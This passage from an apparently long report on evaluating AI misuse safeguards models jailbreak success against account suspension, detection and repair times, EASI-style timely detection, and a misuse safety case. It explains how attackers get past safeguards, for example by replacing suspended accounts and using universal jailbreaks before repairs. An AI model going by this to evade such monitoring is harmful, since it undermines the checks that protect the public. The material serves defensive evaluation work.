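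The rise from 11 to 14 days doesn't necessarily mean that defenders became slower, because a larger share of long-running intrusions would raise the overall median even if defenders found each type of intruder as fast as before. Mandiant attributes the rise mainly to the number of long-running espionage and North Korean cases. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attacker groups it observed in 2025, twice their share in 2024. Kutscher, who heads Mandiant's consulting business, instead points to attackers' growing skill at evading defences. Both explanations could be right, and comparing the medians for each type of attack in both years would help to separate them.

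### Timing the staff behind an AI monitor

The AI tests in earlier sections measured effort and catch rates, and the two monitor studies counted conversations and prompts. None of them measured how many hours a company's staff would take to notice a real bypass. A company could measure this by planting completed bypasses that use a harmless stand-in subject in its live logs, without telling the people who review alerts.

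A control team would record exactly when each bypass was planted and when a member of staff confirmed it. The planting times should be random and include nights and weekends, when monitors still run but analysts may not be working. If staff confirm all 29 of 29 planted bypasses within a day, the company can claim with 95% confidence that they would confirm at least 90% of similar bypasses within that time.

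The claim holds only if the 29 results are independent. An analyst who recognises one planted bypass will easily find others from the same account or with the same method, so the control team should vary both. The red team can also plant only the kinds of bypass it already knows how to make, so a monitor that finds them all within a day might still never detect a universal jailbreak that somebody invents next month.

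## What do the figures together show about a stack's weak points?

The invented service lets through 6 attempts in 1,000, so an attacker with unlimited attempts needs about 167 on average to get through. An attacker with one account may not get that many, because failed attempts set off flags that lead to suspension. The chance of a full bypass therefore depends on both the success rate and the rate at which failures get the account suspended.

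### The race between success and suspension

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads to suspension with probability *d*. Let *S* be the chance of succeeding before suspension. The attacker either succeeds at once or fails, keeps the account and is back where they started, so *S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*. Solving for *S* gives

*S* = *p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*).

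With *p* = 0.006 and *d* = 0.02, the chance is about 23% per account. Either halving *p* or doubling *d* would reduce it to about 13%, so the two improvements are equally effective on a single account.

Companies more often ban an account after a set number of flags, but this changes little. If each failure has a 30% chance of raising a flag and the ban comes at the 15th flag, an attacker still gets 50 failures on average and has about a 26% chance of success.

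The attacker's ability to get new accounts matters much more. If the attacker can replace suspended accounts, five accounts give a 73% chance of at least one success and ten give 93%. A success still takes 167 attempts on average, and suspensions only mean that the attacker needs about 3.3 replacement accounts along the way. If an attempt takes five minutes and a new account takes ten, suspensions add about half an hour to 14 hours of work. If identity checks make a new account take ten hours, suspensions add 33 hours. An exercise that measures *d* should therefore also measure how long it takes to get a new account.

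The formula also assumes that attackers learn nothing. If *p* instead doubles with each new account, from 0.006 to 0.012 and then 0.024, three accounts give a 79% chance of success, compared with 55% without learning. The company can also learn what the attacker tried from the logs of a suspended account.

An intruder in a company network has a harder task, since a single break-in can take hundreds of actions and the defenders may notice any of them. If each of 500 actions has a 1% chance of discovery, the intruder completes them all unnoticed less than 1% of the time. If the chance is 0.01% per action, the intruder does so 95% of the time. This may help explain why *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (Spey and Rogozinski, 2024), using a statistical model checked against real data, found that a successful intruder must be several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than the defender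 is at detecting intruders. CISA's red teams went unnoticed for months, so some intruders evidently have that advantage, or some defenders give it to them by leaving alerts unread.

Suspension also has to take effect quickly. If an automated attacker makes another 100 attempts between the flag that triggers suspension and the moment the account closes, the chance of success per account rises from 23% to 58%.

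### Detection that comes in time

*Time-based security explained* (Schwartau, 1998) gives practitioners formulas for comparing an attacker's time with a defender's. The basic rule is *P* > *D* + *R*, which means that protection must hold for longer than detection and response take together. In Schwartau's example, a jewellery shop's alarm goes off after one second and the robbers expect the police two minutes later. If the window offers no protection, they have 121 seconds in the shop. A window that resisted for three minutes would satisfy the rule.

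In a 2000 article, Schwartau argued that faster detection and reaction let an organisation rely less on protection, which he called unmeasurable. The hours a red team needs to get past a defence do give a rough measure of protection. Fast detection and reaction also cannot fully replace it, because closing an account does not take back a dangerous answer the user has already read.

Engineers who protect nuclear sites apply a similar rule at every sensor along an intruder's path. Aragon (2013), in *Physical Protection System Design*, calls it the principle of timely detection. The guards' response time must be shorter than the time the intruder still needs after the first detection. The last point on the path where this holds is the *critical detection point*, and an alarm after that point comes too late for the guards to stop the intruder.

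Take three layers and a response that needs 20 minutes.

| Layer | Chance of detection | Time left before the goal | Can the response arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 40 minutes | Yes |
| Second | 50% | 15 minutes | No |
| Third | 80% | 5 minutes | No |

If the layers miss independently, the chance that at least one detects the intruder is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 93%. But only the first layer can detect the intruder in time, and its chance of doing so is 30%. *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) lists cumulative detection and timely detection as separate measures of effectiveness, and here they differ by a factor of about three.

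The same arithmetic shows which improvements are worth buying.

| Change | Overall detection | Timely detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 30% |
| Third layer detects 99% instead of 80% | 99.7% | 30% |
| First layer detects 60% instead of 30% | 96% | 60% |
| Response takes 10 minutes instead of 20 | 93% | 65% |
| Barrier after the second layer adds 10 minutes | 93% | 65% |
| Response takes 4 minutes | 93% | 93% |

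A third layer with a nearly perfect catch rate would still stop nobody. The barrier that delays the intruder has to come after the second layer, because if it came before, the intruder would be only 15 minutes from the goal when the second alarm sounded.

Real times vary, so a response that is slightly too slow on average will sometimes arrive in time. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, introduced a calculation that allows for this, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, and it was simple enough for a pocket calculator. It also appears in *EASI Model*, an appendix to Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook on physical protection. For each sensor *i*, let *a*<sub>*i*</sub> be the probability that it detects the intruder and the alarm reaches the guards, and *r*<sub>*i*</sub> the probability that they then arrive in time. For three sensors, the chance of interrupting the intruder is

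*a*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *a*<sub>1</sub>)*a*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *a*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *a*<sub>2</sub>)*a*<sub>3</sub>*r*<sub>3</sub>.

In *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, Bennett and Sasser (1978) work through the case of a saboteur at a nuclear site. A camera outside has a 30% chance of spotting the saboteur, and sensors on two locked doors each have a 97% chance. An alarm reaches the guards 90% of the time, and they need four minutes on average to respond. When passing the camera, the saboteur still has 7.6 minutes of work left. That falls to 3.6 minutes at the first door sensor and only six seconds at the second.

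The guards almost certainly receive some alarm (98.8%), but the chance of interruption is only 35%. The camera contributes 27 percentage points (0.3 × 0.9). An alarm from the first door sensor leaves the guards 24 seconds short on average, so they arrive in time only about 13% of the time, which adds the other eight points. Raising the camera's detection rate from 30% to 80% would increase the chance of interruption to 75%, and halving the response time would increase it to 91%.

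In Bennett and Sasser's other example, a thief has to carry material back out of the site, and the chance of interruption is 91% with the same average response time. The sensors and times differ somewhat between the two examples, but the results differ mainly because a thief still has a long way to go after the outer door. So the figure depends on when the organisers consider the attacker's goal achieved.

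The same is true of the six bypasses in the invented AI service. Staff confirmed four of them, after 2, 5, 9 and 30 hours. For bypass D, they then took 11 hours to close the account and block the method. Suppose the response always takes 11 hours. Staff then stop four of the six in time if the attacker needs answers over three days to do any harm, two if 18 hours are enough, and none if a single answer is enough.

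EASI has limits that carry over to computer defences. It multiplies the sensors' chances of missing an intruder as if they were independent. Bennett and Sasser assume that the guards who arrive are strong enough to hold up the intruder, which in an AI service would mean that closing one account stops the attacker. The calculation also covers only one path, but an intruder can choose among many. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1* is a training program that searches for the paths with the lowest chance of interruption. Sandia has also criticised the traditional practice of adding up the times for an intruder's tasks, because it largely ignores uncertainty and the loss of efficiency when people do several hard tasks in a row.

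### Reading three profiles

Suppose silent scoring shows that an input classifier catches 70% of attempts, but that later layers would have caught all of those too. This suggests that the company could retune the classifier towards the attempts that now get through, or remove it if it annoys customers. Before removing it, the company should check how many of its flags come from the classifier. If most of them do, and *d* falls from 0.02 to 0.005 without it, an attacker's chance of success per account rises from 23% to 55%, even though the later layers block just as much as before.

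In the retest, live testers would attack the full stack with and without the classifier. With a full-bypass rate of 0.6%, each arm needs about 3,900 independent attempts for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A smaller arm with the overlapping layer also off would show how useful the classifier is as a backup.

A different layer stops only one attempt in ten but alerts staff to most attempts within a minute. Money is probably better spent on the response to those alerts than on making the layer harder to pass, which a manager might choose after looking only at its catch rate. If the attacker needs another half hour and analysts don't open alerts until the next morning, an automatic suspension or a delay behind this layer would make the alerts early enough to act on.

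To confirm that, the red team should attack again without warning the defenders, and a control team should time how long the account stays open after the alert. The company also needs to test the new rule on ordinary traffic without letting it suspend anyone. If the company handles a million conversations a day and the rule is wrong in one of every 10,000, it would wrongly suspend a hundred customers a day.

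The third profile is a stack that took testers 200 hours to beat once and almost no time after that. Raising *d* for failed attempts does little in this case. If the reusable method works 90% of the time, the race formula gives a 99.8% chance of success before suspension, because the attacker hardly ever fails. The company needs to notice successes and repair the weakness quickly. If attackers use the method 20 times a day and repair takes 30 days, the 200-hour search averages 20 minutes per use. Doubling the search to 400 hours raises that average to 40 minutes, while repairing the weakness within a day raises it to ten hours.

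After a repair, people who did not take part in the first search make a new one rather than replaying the old attack, and their hours are counted from zero. If they find a variant of the old attack in five hours, the company has repaired one hole in a layer that is still weak.

### How long repair takes

Ordinary software can be slow to repair. *SoK* (2026) examines 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes reported flaws to software vendors and gives them 120 days to provide a fix. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Attackers are faster. Among flaws listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median delay was two to five days in every year since 2022. That figure excludes flaws that attackers exploited later or not at all, so it describes only the urgent cases.

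*After Cheap Discovery* (2026) cites Verizon's figures for flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Organisations fully fixed 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. The paper argues that writing a patch takes little time and effort compared with checking what else it might break, scheduling releases and waiting for customers to upgrade. The developer of an AI service can update a classifier on its own machines without waiting for customers, but still has to check that the new version does not block more legitimate requests.

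Repair times, like detection times, depend on when the clock starts. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) separates three patching measures: how quickly a vendor fixes a flaw once informed, how long the flaw exists in total, and how long the public waits for a patch. If criminals use a jailbreak for 20 days before anyone reports it and the developer fixes it the next day, the developer can claim a repair time of one day, even though the exposure lasted 21 days.

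### From the figures to a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose AI model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts only misuse attempts that last more than two weeks.

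The argument begins with a red-team exercise in which experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the path to the harm, and each tester tries to get as many answered as possible. This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they got answered as they spent more time evading safeguards. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the unprotected model.

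Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main exercise, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds to their score the time needed to replace it. A second red team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts.

The developer then converts the extra time into risk with what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Let *r* be the number of requests fulfilled, *Q* the number an attacker can use per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) the time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. The link between the two situations is

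*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*),

where *p*<sub>pre</sub> and *p*<sub>post</sub> are the chances of causing the harm after a given time, before and after the developer adds safeguards. The attacker makes the same progress as before but takes longer, and some attackers give up first. The expected damage per year is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success over all the lengths of time that attackers persist. Subtracting the damage expected if nobody had deployed the model gives the uplift.

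An invented example shows how time to jailbreak and time to repair affect the result. An attacker needs 60 answers and can use three a day. There are 20 attempts a year, and one in ten attackers who get all 60 answers succeeds. Without the AI model there would be 0.1 successes a year. Each repair fully blocks the current jailbreak, so the attacker has to find another.

| Safeguards | Jailbreaks needed | Days to get all 60 answers | Attackers who persist that long | Successes a year | Uplift |
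|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 days to find a jailbreak, repair after 1 day | 20 | 60 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 days to find a jailbreak, repair after 7 days | 3 | 26 | 40% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 days to find a jailbreak, repair after 7 days | 3 | 32 | 35% | 0.7 | 0.6 |

When jailbreaks are fixed weekly, making them twice as hard to find barely reduces the risk. Fixing them daily reduces it a great deal, because each jailbreak then yields only three useful answers.

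The hypothetical developer in the safety case also makes repairs every 24 hours. But in the exercise, a tester with a universal jailbreak could get every request answered in an afternoon, before any repair. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer make a repair after 24 hours or three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. This limit relies on the experts' assumption that a novice can't benefit from more than three fulfilled requests a day.

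Safeguards can also fail after release. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and the developer can't block it. With their example settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still have weeks of other work to do. The developer commits to correcting the problem within one month, if necessary by restricting access to the model. Schwartau's rule applies here on a longer timescale, with the attackers' remaining work as the protection. The month has to include the time taken to notice the jailbreak, because a developer that took ten weeks to notice it and another month to act would miss the three-month deadline. Clymer and colleagues say that a month would be far too slow for harms that take only days, and they leave those to future work.

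Most of the other inputs come from judgement.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to evade safeguards | Red-team measurements, which the developer extrapolates |
| Time that bans add | A separate red team, plus experts' allowance for illegal methods that testers can't use |
| Requests an attacker can use per day, and chance of success with an unprotected model | Experts' reading of tests of the model's capabilities |
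| Number of attempts, attackers' persistence, damage per success, and chance of success without AI | Experts' estimates |

In the invented example, if 20% of attackers persisted for 60 days instead of 10%, the uplift with daily repairs would triple from 0.1 to 0.3 successes a year. No red-team exercise can measure that percentage. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is more useful than no model. That seems right for comparing two versions of the safeguards, because the number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out. But the safety case has to compare the developer's risk with a fixed threshold, and that comparison depends on both numbers. The developer can choose pessimistic inputs, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much pessimism would raise false alarms.

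AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards, document the evidence, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether all this is sufficient. The evidence can come from red-teaming the whole stack or single components. AISI also asks developers to describe "maintenance safeguards", which keep the others effective over time. If a stack is hard to beat the first time but easy afterwards, its developer depends mainly on these maintenance safeguards, which a table of catch rates would not include.

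The principles do not specify how many hours of resistance are enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example safety case as one way to set such thresholds. Sanders describes a similar earlier project, in which an assurance case for a messaging system combined logical arguments, experiments and an executable model of the design. The engineers planned to use the models to direct later tests to the parts that mattered most for security.

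### Teams that optimise the figure

A common objection to these measurements is that people will improve the figure instead of the defence. A team can easily raise its catch rate by lowering the threshold until customers suffer, or shorten its time to detection by counting an unread alert as a detection. *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (2026) points out that repair data can depend on how the organisation defines closure, so a team can also look faster by closing cases early. Even the restricted mean that Talokar and colleagues use can improve when jailbreaks take longer to find but attackers eventually break just as many prompts.

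*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the successful attacks in Anthropic's bounty programme for its prototype classifiers appeared to target the weakest component, which was the evaluation protocol rather than the safeguards. None of these attacks was a universal jailbreak. Testers received payouts once their answers had half the detail of an unprotected model's, according to the paper, so they had little reason to look for anything more powerful. The payment rules therefore partly determined what the exercise measured.

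One way to expose gaming is to report each figure with another that gets worse when someone games the first. For example, a team that lowers its alert threshold to raise its catch rate will also raise its false-positive rate. If a team stops the detection clock at the first alert, readers will see a wide gap between the alert and the closing of the account, provided the organisers publish both times.

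Another is to pay the red team for breaking the defence. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a flat wage plus a bonus, and paying participants in a public bounty only for fulfilled requests. Testers should hold no shares in the developer, since a good attack might delay a product launch. The developer may train its safeguards on the testers' requests only through the same repair process that it uses for the public. Otherwise, the safeguards will work better against this red team than against anyone else.

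Test material needs similar protection. Timm and colleagues have turned their leaderboard into a minimum standard for safeguards, and they suggest that developers could use the same method to generate data for improving their safeguards. A developer that trained on the 67 building blocks would probably do well against new combinations of them but learn little about its resistance to other attacks. Keeping some blocks secret for testing would help. Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard does not guarantee security, and they plan to expand it as attacks develop.

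Changing the test makes it harder to game, but scores from different versions cannot be compared directly. If a model scores worse on version 2 than its predecessor did on version 1, its safeguards may be weaker or the test may be harder. The organisers can distinguish these explanations by running both versions on the same frozen stack whenever they change the test.
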